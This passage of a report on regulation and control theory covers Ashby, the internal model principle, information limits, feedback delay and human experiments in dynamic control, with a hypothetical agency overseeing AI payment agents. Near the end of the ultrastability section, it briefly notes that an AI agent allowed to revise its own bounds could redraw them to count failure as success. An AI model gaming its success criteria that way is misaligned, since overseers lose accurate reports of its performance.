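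The copy covers only the disturbance's behaviour over time. Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that a designer needs knowledge of the room to keep the loop stable, but the principle does not require the controller to model the room. He also points out that a simple on/off thermostat contains no integrator. The principle does not apply where some error is tolerated, and most households are content with a thermostat that lets the temperature cycle within a band and never achieves exact regulation.

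The classical theorem is also restricted to linear systems whose properties don't change with time, and there is no equally general version for nonlinear ones. The popular wording is that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment, but Harwood writes in *The Internal Model Principle* that "every word needs a footnote" in that sentence.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, supplied several of the footnotes. They restated a later, more abstract form of the principle and identified four assumptions:

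- The world divides into an environment, a plant (the thing under control) and a controller, and nothing the other two do affects the environment.
- From any starting point, the system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller no longer needs to react to the plant.
- In the long run, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

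They needed the last assumption to prove that the controller models the environment, but they found it hard to justify in practice. Without it, they could still prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself. The third assumption also fails in common situations. For example, if there is noise and the target is a band, the controller must keep reacting to stay inside the band.

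In this theorem, a model is a simplified copy that keeps in step with the original. Several states of the system may correspond to one state of the controller, but whenever the system changes state, the controller moves to the corresponding state. Baltieri and colleagues showed that an observer can treat each controller state as a belief that the system is in one of the matching states. These beliefs then change as Bayesian reasoning requires, but with a list of possibilities rather than probabilities. This reasoning is limited because the controller has stopped reacting, and new observations never change what it "believes".

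### Beliefs in the eye of the observer

The same group removed most of these assumptions by treating the model as part of an observer's description of the regulator instead of part of the regulator itself. Virgo and colleagues count an agent as a good regulator if the agent and its environment have some set of joint states, all within the acceptable bounds, that they never leave once inside. They proved that an observer can always ascribe to such an agent beliefs that are consistent with what it senses and does.

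For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environmental states that can accompany it within the set. Suppose that in normal operation a thermostat's heater is on only while the room is between 18 and 20 degrees, and off only while it is between 19 and 21. The observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 18 and 20. After the thermostat acts and receives a new reading, a reasoner with that belief could rule out some temperatures. Every temperature that remains must be on the list for the thermostat's next state. That list may also include temperatures the reasoner could rule out, because the definition lets the agent forget information.

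This theorem covers every regulator that meets the definition, whether or not it is optimal or simple, but the model it guarantees may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one internal state, so the belief an observer ascribes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model, because a regulator as simple as a doorstop is enough for some tasks. Their proof is for deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and they don't think it is obvious how to extend it to chance events.

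Ruffini kept the model inside the regulator but measured it differently. He compared the records of outcomes with the regulator on and off, measuring each record's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that could print it. If regulation shortens this program by Δ bits, then the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator, given the regulated record, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), where M is the number of bits that the regulator's program saves in describing the world. The bound therefore halves for each bit by which M falls short of Δ.

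The theorem assumes that the world and the regulator are deterministic programs and that shorter programs are more probable in advance. It does not require linearity or any assumption about how often disturbances occur. Under the theorem, a regulator without a model is improbable but not impossible. The lock that held the clock's hand at 12 in the previous section is an example. "Lock the hand" is a very short program, so it can share only a few bits with the world, yet it turns a long, irregular record into a string of twelves. The theorem gives this pairing a low probability based on the twelves alone, but someone who can see the lock has better evidence. There is also no general way to compute the shortest program, so a practical test has to use the sizes of compressed files.

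### Agents that can pursue many goals

A different approach starts from competence at many tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that accept a goal as an instruction, such as reaching one state and then another. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps that the agent must complete in order. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

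√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent either-or goals and records which half it pursues. A competent agent tends to choose the half that is more likely to succeed, so its choices imply an estimate of how likely each half is. With enough of these choices, the probability can be estimated closely. For an agent that handles goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound limits the error in estimating a probability of 0.5 to 0.075. In experiments, the average error of the extracted models fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

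For a rare event, however, with a probability of 0.001, the bound for the same agent is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions without having learned that the event is possible. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can extract such a model from the choices of an agent that is competent only at goals concerning the next step. Such an agent can know which action is best without knowing how likely it is to work.

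Their proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and that the environment has finitely many states, fixed probabilities and a way to reach every state from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and to less general agents. In both papers the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but this does not prove that any part of the agent stores the model as a map. Researchers also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes learned simulators, video generators and predictors of future states, and notes that none of them has to capture every aspect of an environment.

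Wentworth and Richens et al. thus reach similar conclusions from different starting points. A regulator with one fixed goal may need to know very little about the system. The need for a model grows with the number of tasks the regulator may face and how far ahead it must plan.

### What an agency would have to represent

Suppose an agency oversees AI agents that make purchases over a payment network, and aims to keep failed payments below 1 per cent. It can leave the network alone, slow down all the agents or suspend one provider. As with the counting of disturbances, the agency needs to distinguish two conditions of the network in its model only if they require different actions.

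On this test, the agency has to represent how close failures are to the limit and whether they come from one provider or many. It also needs to know whether agents from different providers depend on the same AI model, because a fault in that model could make them all fail together, and suspending one provider would not help. It can ignore what the agents are buying, how they word their messages and how they make decisions, unless these change which of the three actions is right. The number of agents matters only because of the load they put on the network.

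The list depends on the goal. If the legislature later asks the agency to compensate people for unauthorized purchases, the agency must know which agent acted for whom. If it kept only a summary of failure rates, it lacks that information, like the caretaker who threw away the forecast. An agency that expects new tasks therefore has reason to keep more detailed records than its present task requires, or to make providers keep them.

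The agency needs little more than a rule and a current count to suspend a provider whose agents are failing now. Planning ahead requires more, because the agency must estimate how the network will change in response to the number of agents it admits next month. Years of success at either task would not prove that the agency's model includes a rare collapse, since the agency could have done well on ordinary days without learning that a collapse was possible.

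The theorems help least when the agents, or the people who run them, respond to the agency. Conant and Ashby held the probabilities of the system's states fixed, the internal model principle assumes an environment that no controller affects, and Richens and colleagues assume that actions always have the same probabilities of success. If the agency inspects every provider that exceeds 100 payments a minute, some providers will stay at 99. Random inspections would leave them no safe rate, so the randomness that Conant and Ashby removed as unnecessary can be useful against an opponent who adapts. The agency would also need a model that includes how providers react to its rules.

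Conant and Ashby wrote that if the system's statistics drift slowly, the best regulator is still a model, but one that must change with the system. This helps only if the agency can revise its model faster than the agents change. If providers update their agents every week and the agency needs a month of data to estimate how the agents behave, its model will already be out of date.

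## What theory says about acting on errors and acting on causes

An agency whose model is always a month out of date could stop forecasting and correct errors after they occur. Ashby's game of rows and columns can't show whether this would work, because in the game the regulator sees the disturbance and responds before there is any outcome. Ashby noted that this assumes the regulator moves faster than the system, as when a mouse reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike, or a port learns by cable that a ship with a perishable cargo is on its way.

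Many regulators can't act before a disturbance affects the system. A water bath's thermostat can't respond to a cold flask until the flask is in the water and the temperature has begun to fall. When people move to high altitudes, their bodies make extra red blood cells only after a long shortage of oxygen. In both of these examples from Ashby, the regulator detects the disturbance only through its effects on the system.

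### Why feedback can't be perfect

Ashby changed one rule of his game, so that the regulator had to choose its response from the outcome alone. He stated, without giving the formal proof, that such a regulator achieves nothing, however it is built. A short proof uses the clock with twelve positions. Suppose the regulator's rule pairs a final position of 12 with the response "back two hours". A hand that ends at 12 must then have been knocked to 2. The same reasoning applies to every other final hour, so no two disturbances can end at the same hour, and twelve disturbances produce twelve outcomes.

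The rule is odd because the response depends on an outcome that the response helps to produce. A real feedback loop takes time. Somebody who sees the hand at 5 can turn it back to 12 a moment later, so the proof shows only that the first outcome goes unregulated.

Ashby's second argument applies to loops that run over time. An error-controlled regulator gets its information about disturbances from variations in the outcome. The better it works, the less the outcome varies and the less information it receives. If it held the outcome constant, it would receive none, so it can only partly succeed. Conant and Ashby later called this kind of regulation "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and held that higher organisms evolve towards acting on causes.

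In 1956 Ashby had viewed error control more favorably, considering it "of the greatest importance and widest applicability". He reasoned that many essential variables move gradually from safe to fatal, so small errors can provide the information needed to prevent large ones. For example, an animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and a mild shortage of water can prompt it to drink.

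### What accumulated error can do

Control engineers can answer Ashby with the integrator, which underlies the internal model principle. It adds up past errors and bases its response on the total. Suppose a cold spell would keep a room 8 degrees below its target without more heating. Each hour, the controller increases the heating by enough to offset half of the current error. The error falls from 8 degrees to 4, 2, 1 and so on, and after ten hours it is less than a hundredth of a degree.

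This is consistent with Ashby's argument about information. Once the error is gone, the controller receives no new information, but its running total preserves what it has already received, which is enough to counter a constant disturbance. Conant and Ashby's criticism still partly holds, because the controller did nothing about the 8 degrees in the first hour.

The controller does less well if the disturbance keeps changing. If the cold deepens by one degree every hour, the error settles at 2 degrees. If the outside temperature instead pushes the room one degree up or down at random each hour, with equal odds, the controller is always correcting an error that has already passed. The variance of the room's temperature (the average squared distance from the target) is then a third higher than if the controller had done nothing.

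Slow information causes a different problem, because corrections based on old readings can prolong an error or make it grow. Heylighen (2014), in *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation*, writes that a regulator only needs to sense the direction of a deviation, because a sustained series of corrections will eventually suppress it. That claim is too strong when readings are delayed. Suppose the controller tries to offset the whole error each hour instead of half. With fresh readings, it removes the 8-degree error in one hour. If its readings are an hour old, the errors run 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 and keep repeating, although every correction opposes the error in the reading. If the readings are two hours old, the swings grow, and the error reaches −16 and then 24.

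Offsetting only half the error makes the swings die away in both cases. A regulator with old information can therefore keep the system stable by making smaller corrections, but it will remove errors more slowly than a regulator with fresh information could.

### When nobody can read the cause

Cause control has no such lag, but it needs a cause that the regulator can read in time and a response known to counter it. Heylighen gives the example of a person who shuts their eyes at a sudden movement near their face. This protects the eyes if something is flying towards them, but makes it harder to dodge something flying towards another part of the face. In Ashby's example, a railway signalman knows that fog has arrived, but he can't see where the trains are, so he doesn't know which signals to change.

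A purely cause-controlled regulator also can't detect its own errors. Suppose an outdoor sensor detects the 8-degree cold spell at once, but its rule supplies only 90 per cent of the heat needed. The room stays 0.8 degrees too cold for as long as the cold lasts, because nothing measures the room's temperature. Feedback alone starts with a much larger error but eliminates it. Its hourly errors add up to 16 however long the cold spell lasts. The outdoor sensor's total reaches 16 after twenty hours and keeps growing, so the sensor does worse in a longer cold spell.

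A controller with both sensors does better than a controller with only one. The forecast removes 7.2 degrees of error immediately and feedback halves what is left each hour, so the hourly errors add up to only 1.6 degrees. If the disturbance is an open window, which the outdoor sensor can't detect, the controller works as ordinary feedback. Ashby noted that shivering also combines the two methods, since it can begin because the body has cooled or earlier, at the sight of something that will bring cold.

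### What a bit of information buys

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), worked out how much a regulator can gain from information. They compared open-loop controllers, which act without any information about the state of the system, with closed-loop controllers, which measure the state and act on the measurement. Their main theorem is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

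The amount by which a closed-loop controller lowers a system's entropy, ΔH(closed), is at most ΔH(open) + I, where ΔH(open) is the most that any open-loop controller could lower it and I is the information, in bits, that the closed-loop controller has about the state when it acts. Each bit of information therefore allows a further reduction of at most one bit beyond what open-loop control can achieve.

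On the clock, twelve equally likely positions have an entropy of 3.58 bits. If the regulator can only turn the hand by a fixed amount, acting without information achieves nothing, because every hour remains equally likely. Suppose a sensor shows which quarter of the face the hand is in, which is 2 bits of information. The regulator can then turn the hand back by zero, three, six or nine hours so that it always ends at 1, 2 or 3. Three equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the 2 bits of information have removed exactly 2 bits of uncertainty.

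Touchette and Lloyd distinguished actions that rearrange a system's states, such as turning the hand, from actions that force many states into a few, such as locking the hand at 12. If the regulator can lock the hand, ΔH(open) is the full 3.58 bits.

Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gives an intuitive reason for the limit. A closed-loop controller amounts to a collection of open-loop controllers, and the measurement determines which one is used. Among states that the measurement doesn't distinguish, the controller still acts without knowing which state it faces, as in open-loop control. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an online guide to the theorem, calls open-loop policies "blind" and closed-loop policies "sighted".

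The theorem also implies that if an agent lowers the entropy of its surroundings by more than a blind policy could, it must have had information about their initial state. *Goal directed optimisation requires information*, a later post on the same website, builds on this inference. The information may be much less than a model. The sensor on the clock, for example, distinguishes only four quarters and detects nothing about what knocks the hand.

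A regulator may fall short of the theorem's limit because it can waste information or use it to produce the wrong outcome. Touchette and Lloyd described the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, but it does not guarantee control. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the limit for a single action, so a regulator needs a continuing supply of information when the system keeps generating new uncertainty.

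The limit is the same whether the controller learned the state from an error or from the error's cause. In these terms, acting on causes helps because the information arrives earlier, not because each bit allows more control.

### Quantities that grow by themselves

Touchette and Lloyd applied their theorem to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow at every step. Engineers have a related result for linear systems, the data-rate theorem. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter (2004) with investigating how limited measurements affect the control and stability of linear systems.

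Suppose a regulator knows only that a quantity lies somewhere in an interval one unit wide. The quantity doubles every hour, so an hour later the interval is two units wide. One bit of feedback can show which half of the interval contains the quantity, which brings the uncertainty back to one unit. In general, if the quantity is multiplied by *a* at each step, the interval widens by a factor of *a*, while *R* bits of feedback per step can narrow it by a factor of at most 2^R. The regulator can keep the uncertainty from growing only if 2^R is at least *a*, or equivalently, if *R* is at least log₂ *a*.

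In practice R must be larger than log₂ *a*, because new disturbances keep arriving. If the quantity doubles every hour and disturbances add one unit of uncertainty each hour, then with one bit of feedback an hour the interval widens by one unit every hour without limit. With two bits an hour it settles at 2 units, and with three bits at 1⅓. The more feedback the regulator has beyond the minimum, the more closely it can hold the quantity.

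When several quantities grow independently, the feedback needed to control them adds up, while quantities that shrink by themselves need none. Controlling a thousand independent quantities that double at each step takes more than 1,000 bits of feedback per step. The required rate depends on how long a step lasts. Ashby's general, who could dictate 500 bits a minute, could send that much in just over two minutes a day if the quantities doubled daily. If they doubled every second, then even dictating continuously he could control only eight of them.

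This calculation depends on the thousand quantities being independent. If they always rise and fall together because they have a common cause, they count as one, and slightly more than one bit per step is enough.

Only information that distinguishes states requiring different corrections counts toward the theorem's minimum. An agency may receive millions of bits of reports a day and still fall short if few of those bits concern the quantity that is growing, or if its staff can't read the reports in time.

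### Delay, and what a buffer buys

A regulator may receive enough information but receive it too late. If a deviation doubles every *d* days and the loop delay is *L* days, the deviation grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the correction takes effect. A deviation that doubles daily grows 512-fold during a nine-day delay, but only about 1.3-fold during a ten-hour delay.

The same formula gives the longest delay that keeps a deviation within the acceptable limit. A deviation that starts at 1 per cent of the limit reaches it after 6.6 doublings. With daily doubling the regulator has less than a week to act, and with hourly doubling it has less than seven hours. Doubling the limit adds only one doubling time, whereas halving the rate of growth doubles the time available. The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate, so it overstates the effect of long delays in systems where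 growth slows as they run out of people to infect, goods to sell or parts to break.

Buffers can give time to respond, but how much depends on how the disturbance grows. If a bank with a £100 million reserve loses £1 million a day, the reserve lasts 100 days, and one twice as large would last 200. If the losses instead start at £1 million and double every day, they total £127 million by the end of the seventh day, so the £100 million reserve runs out that day. A £200 million reserve would last only one day longer.

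A buffer that slows the growth helps much more. If a limit on withdrawals made losses double every three days instead of every day, they would grow 8-fold during a nine-day loop instead of 512-fold.

A buffer alone can't hold a system in a state that takes active effort to maintain. Heylighen points out that a reservoir supplies no water where it never rains, and that fur alone can't keep an animal warmer than its surroundings. His version of the law of requisite variety includes a term for buffering, measured in bits, but none for time, so it doesn't show how long a reserve will last.

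### When correction increases fluctuation

Late or badly aimed correction can be worse than none. The economist Milton Friedman derived an exact condition for this in a 1953 essay on government policies for full employment. Let X be how the target (national income, for example) would have moved without the policy, and let Y be what the policy adds to it. If σ is the standard deviation, which measures the size of fluctuations, and ρ is the correlation between X and Y, then

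σ²(X + Y) = σ²(X) + σ²(Y) + 2ρσ(X)σ(Y)

The policy reduces fluctuation only if the left-hand side is smaller than σ²(X). The last two terms must therefore add up to less than zero, which happens when

ρ < −σ(Y) / (2σ(X))

If the policy's effects are as large as the fluctuations they are meant to cancel, the correlation must be below −0.5 to reduce the variance, so pushing in the right direction slightly more often than in the wrong one isn't enough. A policy with effects half as large needs only a correlation below −0.25. At a correlation of exactly −0.5, the full-sized policy leaves the variance unchanged, while the half-sized one cuts it by a quarter. A regulator should therefore make smaller corrections when its timing or aim is less reliable.

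The condition explains why the controller that chased coin tosses failed. Each toss was independent of the ones before, so corrections based on earlier tosses had zero correlation with the current one and could only add to the variance. The condition also limits how late a policy can be. Suppose income rises and falls in a regular yearly wave, and the policy is a perfect mirror image of the wave but arrives late. The correlation stays below −0.5 only if the delay is less than two months, which is a sixth of the cycle. A policy six months late would double the size of the swings.

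None of this favours cause control as such. A forecast that is often wrong also produces a weak correlation, and a large intervention based on it can do as much harm as a late correction. The correlation is also hard to measure, because once a policy is in force nobody can observe what the target would have done without it. Variance is only one standard of success, and people might reasonably accept a policy that makes ordinary fluctuations slightly larger but prevents rare disasters.

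### A second loop that changes the rules

A regulator with a fixed rule fails if the rule stops suiting the system. If an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that the heater comes on when the room is too warm, feedback drives the temperature further from its target. Ashby's solution was a second, slower loop. The first loop handles everyday disturbances by its current rule. The second acts only when the essential variable stays out of bounds, and it keeps changing the first loop's rule until the variable returns. A device that rewired the backwards thermostat at random after every hour out of bounds would soon find the right wiring and keep it.

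Ashby called this arrangement ultrastability. In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) matches the two loops to two kinds of disturbance that Ashby thought many organisms face. Small, frequent impulses affect the main variables, while occasional sudden changes alter the conditions under which those variables interact. Di Paolo adds that the mechanisms in real organisms have yet to be specified.

In 1948 Ashby built the homeostat, a machine made from four connected Royal Air Force bomb control units, to demonstrate the idea. Each unit had a magnet on top that could swing away from its central position, and the machine's task was to bring all four magnets back. While the magnets were out of bounds, switches kept changing the electrical connections to values Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. When the magnets settled within bounds, a relay stopped the changes. An observer who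 couldn't see the table would have thought the machine was trying connections at random and keeping those that worked.

The method works because the combined system can rest only when both of its parts are at rest, and the regulator is never at rest while the essential variable is out of bounds. Ashby described such a regulator as a "vetoer" of unwanted resting states. The regulator needs a sensor that can tell good states from bad, and at least one workable rule among those it can try. It doesn't need a forecast or an explanation of why one rule works better than another.

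Ashby thought "trial and error" a misleading name for this process, because the attempts keep repeating and the final success is what matters. He preferred "hunt and stick". One of his examples is flypaper, which catches flies without pursuing them because it is the only place in the room where a fly will stay for good. He conceded that the method is fumbling compared with ordinary feedback and suits tasks in which speed and efficiency matter little.

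The drawback is the number of trials. The search takes two trials on average if each has an even chance of success, and fifty if one rule in fifty works. Remembering failures reduces the average by only about half. In one of Ashby's exercises, finding a particular card in a pack of 52 takes 26.5 attempts on average by turning the cards over in order, and 52 by drawing a card at random and putting it back each time.

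A regulator can find a working rule much faster when its errors give it more information. Suppose a rule has twenty yes-or-no settings and only one combination works. If the regulator learns only whether the whole combination works, random search takes about a million trials on average. If it can test the settings one at a time, it needs about forty. In the children's game "Hot or Cold?", which Ashby also used as an example, a blindfolded player finds a hidden object quickly because a partner tells him whether he is getting closer. An institution that records which part of a rule failed can likewise search much faster than one that records only that something went wrong.

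Each trial also lasts at least one loop delay, because the regulator must wait to see whether the new rule works. An agency that tries one rule a month, with a one-in-fifty chance of success each time, will need more than four years on average. If the system changes after ten months and the agency has to start again, it has only an 18 per cent chance of finding a workable rule before the change. The essential variable remains out of bounds during the search, so the method works only if people can tolerate the failures.

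Ashby's second loop changes the regulator's rule but not the bounds of the acceptable region, because he assumed that somebody outside the system had already chosen the goal. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two loops to AI agents that work on long tasks, but allows the second, slower loop to revise the bounds as well. This could help an agent whose instructions no longer fit its task. It could also let an agent count a failure as a success by redrawing the bounds around whatever state it is in. One option in the slow loop is to ask a human overseer for clarification, which would leave the choice of bounds with people.

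### Choosing between errors and causes

Cause control is the better choice when the first error would be intolerable, the cause gives enough warning and the regulator knows what to do about it. An airport closes its runway before a snowstorm because the first error could be a crash. Feedback is better when causes are many or unknown, early errors do little harm, and the loop is short compared with the time an error takes to double. Most software companies can rely on users' complaints to find minor faults, as long as a fault doesn't spread faster than they can fix it.

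If the first error would be fatal and nobody can observe its cause, neither acting on errors nor acting on causes is enough. The people in charge can add a buffer, restrict what the system can do, or decide not to run it. Better monitoring helps only if it reveals the cause earlier or makes a smaller, survivable error visible.

Combining the methods is usually best, because they have different weaknesses. An agency that oversees AI agents on a payment network could reserve extra capacity for a predictable holiday rush. It could also use feedback to slow the agents whenever failed payments begin to rise, and limit each agent's spending so that errors grow slowly. If failures persisted for several weeks, it could review the rules themselves. Forecasting would help only with causes the agency already understood, but the other measures could also help with unforeseen faults.

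Acting on errors and acting on causes both work less well in an ecosystem that is fast and unpredictable. Regulators cannot act in advance on causes they cannot predict, and errors can multiply before feedback arrives. Human institutions can still regulate such an ecosystem if they can slow the growth of errors, or if something faster than a person runs the first feedback loop and people work on the second. With two loops, people have to choose bounds for the faster one that will remain acceptable for as long as a review takes.

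## Experiments with people and simulated agents as regulators

A regulator with old information can still keep a system stable if it makes small corrections or keeps track of corrections that have not yet taken effect. To test whether people do either, researchers have put them in charge of simulated warehouses, factories and fire brigades. In a simulation, the experimenter knows how long every delay is and can work out how well a good rule would have done, which is rarely possible in a real economy. But the simulation leaves out most of what surrounds a real regulator, such as staff, law and years of experience.

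### The beer distribution game

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the beer distribution game to teach management students about economic dynamics. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they ship beer to the customer below them and decide how much to order from the supplier above or, at the factory, how much to brew. New beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Players may order any number of cases, but they see only their own stock and the orders that reach them, and they may not confer.

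In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper for a 1989 journal article, Sterman (1987) analysed eleven games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Nothing else disturbed the system, but orders and stocks swung in a cycle of about 21 weeks. The swings grew from the retailer to the factory, where weekly orders peaked at 32 cases on average. A rise of four cases in customer purchases had become a rise of 28 at the factory. Researchers call this growth the bullwhip effect.

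A simple rule accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the players' orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Here α is the fraction of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the fraction of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. A player with a β of 0 ignores each order until the beer arrives. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took into account more than two-thirds of the beer they had on order.

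Suppose a player is 12 cases short, orders two-thirds of the gap each week and waits three weeks for delivery. If the player ignores what is on order, the gap looks the same every week, and the player orders 8 cases three times, for a total of 24, twice the shortage. A player who counts the first 8 cases as already on the way sees a gap of only 4 in the second week, and the orders add up to no more than 12.

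The player running the Grizzly team's factory behaved much like the forgetful player. The distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, and the factory's rose from 4 to 50. The factory later held 69 unwanted cases in stock. On the Suds team, the distributor's orders peaked at 50, but the factory's player counted everything on order and tried to close only 35 per cent of the gap each week, and the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

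The players could order any amount, so they had enough variety in Ashby's sense. They also had enough information to do much better. A computer that followed the same kind of rule, using only the players' information, had costs about a tenth of the average team's. It tried to close the whole gap every week but counted every case on order. Sterman chose its settings by simulating this game, an advantage no player had, so the tenfold difference probably overstates what people could have saved. When he replaced the players with rules fitted to their own decisions, costs fell by only about 5 per cent. Most of the excess cost therefore came from the players' consistent habits rather than erratic changes of mind.

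Sterman's selection of games probably made the players look slightly better than they were. Players recorded their games by hand, and he used only 11 of the 48 games because the others contained too many bookkeeping errors. The discarded games tended to have the wildest swings.

After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw customer demand. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed, and some didn't believe him when he showed them the real pattern. Many thought better forecasts would have improved their results. In this report's terms, they wanted to regulate by cause, but the swings came from how they handled feedback. A perfect forecast would not have stopped a player who forgot earlier orders from ordering too much.

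Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, came close to testing this directly. They told all players how likely each level of demand was, and the bullwhip effect still appeared. In a second experiment, they let players see one another's stocks, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

People also make this error when they play alone. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, described a game in which one person made all the investment decisions for a simple simulated economy. Players had complete information and no time limit, but they still produced large cycles by neglecting investments they had already ordered.

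Sterman suggested that in a real economy the equivalent mistake happens between firms, because each firm knows its own orders but not its competitors'. He did not think that real managers forget what they have on order themselves. For example, several developers may each respond to a shortage of offices and together build far too many. He presented this as a hypothesis that needed evidence from real firms. If it is right, a group of agencies that can't see one another's pending measures could overcorrect in the same way, even if each kept perfect records of its own.

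### Delay, feedback strength and practice

The beer game has the same delays every time, so it can't show how much of the trouble comes from delay. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer used a faster task, in which people directed fire-fighting units against a simulated forest fire. They did worse when reports from the units reached them late.

Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied the length of the delay and the strength of the feedback separately. MIT students managed a simulated stock for 30 periods by raising or lowering production. Sales drifted at random by up to 20 units a period and also responded to production. At a feedback strength of +0.6, ten extra units of production raised sales by six, so the stock rose by only four. At −0.6, the same ten units lowered sales by six, so the stock rose by 16. Sales responded to production immediately, after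 two periods or after four. Each student played all 13 combinations of strength and delay in a different order, and knew both in advance.

Diehl scored each trial by dividing the lowest achievable cost by the student's actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. Without feedback, the average score was 0.70. It fell to 0.61 at a feedback strength of 0.3 in either direction and to 0.48 at 0.6. The length of the delay made almost no difference. Averaged over the conditions with feedback, scores were 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with two periods and 0.53 with four.

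These figures don't show that delay is harmless. Only nine students finished the experiment, too few to detect a modest effect. The scoring also compares each student with the best rule under the same delay. If a delay doubled both the student's costs and the lowest achievable costs, the score would not change, even though the absolute cost also matters to an institution.

In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) reported a later experiment on the same question, in which people played repeatedly under conditions designed to help them learn. Their average results improved, but experience did not reduce the severe harm that strong feedback did to their performance. The players adjusted how much weight they gave to different information but did not come to understand how the system behaved.

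Strong feedback is likely wherever the people or agents under regulation respond to the regulator, as when payment providers keep their agents just below the rate that triggers an inspection. Individuals in the experiments did not learn to handle it in a few practice sessions. An agency has more time and has analysts who can simulate the system before acting, so we can't infer from the experiments what it might learn over ten years.

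*In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of 33 studies published from 1978 to 1997, found no single feature of people's thinking or learning style that explained how well they performed. Task complexity usually had a significant effect. An institution may therefore gain more by simplifying the task than by looking for people who are unusually good at control.

### Control without an explanation

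Some people can regulate a system that they can't describe. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent showed this in 1984 with a simulated sugar factory, in which the player chooses how many workers to employ and tries to keep production at 9,000 tons. The player sees what the factory produces but not the formula that determines it. As *Applying Mathematical Optimization Methods to an ACT-R Instance-Based Learning Model* defines the task, production starts at 6,000 tons. In thousands of tons, the next round's production is

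2 × workers (in hundreds) − present production + a random −1, 0 or 1

Employing 900 workers is right when production is already at the target of 9,000 tons. But a player who employs 900 from the start gets 12,000 tons, then 6,000, then 12,000 again, apart from random variation. The solution is to set the number of workers, in hundreds, halfway between present production and the target, both in thousands of tons. When production is 6,000 tons, that means 700 or 800 workers.

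Experimenters usually count a round as a success if production is within 1,000 tons of the target, according to *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions*. Even a player who knows the formula can't succeed every time, because workers come in hundreds. When production is 8,000 tons, the player can aim for 8,000 or 10,000 next time but not for 9,000, and the random part will push production out of range in one such round in three. The best long-run success rate is five rounds in six.

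Most participants did better than chance but couldn't put the system's structure into words. One explanation, described in *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control*, is that people remember what worked in particular situations and repeat it when a similar situation comes up. This fits the earlier conclusion that a regulator with one fixed task may need very little that counts as a model.

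It also suggests a weakness in relying on experienced staff. Remembering past cases helps little in a situation unlike any of them, and an official who can't say why a response works can't easily write it down as a rule for colleagues or a machine. Doing better than chance is also a low standard for a regulator whose failures have serious consequences.

### Reports and workload

Most people don't discover a system's structure by watching the results, so several experiments have changed the information they receive. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* describes an experiment in which people managed simulated software projects. Earlier studies had found that reporting outcomes alone did not improve performance in such tasks. In this experiment, people did best with "cognitive feedback", which explains how the parts of the task affect each other, and second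 best with advice given in advance.

A clearer display has more limited benefits. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), people controlled stock better with graphs than with tables. Their explanations showed they were aware of what made the task complex, but they couldn't deal with it effectively in either format.

The period a report covers also matters, particularly when one person watches several things at once. Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008), in *Feedback design for the control of a dynamic multitasking system*, used a simulation called Tardast, in which one operator tries to get the most out of six simultaneous tasks. In earlier studies, operators who were given a running total of their success fell short of a nearly optimal solution. Neth and colleagues found that operators did better with a figure for the most recent period only. A running total conceals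 recent trouble. If an operator scores 90 per cent for nine minutes and 50 per cent in the tenth, the overall average falls only to 86.

Tardast always has six tasks, so these results don't show how performance changes as an operator takes on more. Researchers studying human–robot teams have approached that question by measuring "fan-out", the number of robots one person can operate at once. If each robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, it occupies its operator for two minutes in every twelve, so one person could look after at most six.

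Even six is optimistic, because it assumes that no two robots need attention at once. If requests arrive at random, some will have to wait. In the simplest queueing model, a request waits two minutes on average before the operator deals with it if the operator is busy half the time, and 18 minutes if the operator is busy nine-tenths of the time. A heavy workload therefore lengthens the loop delay, even if the operator works just as fast and makes no mistakes.

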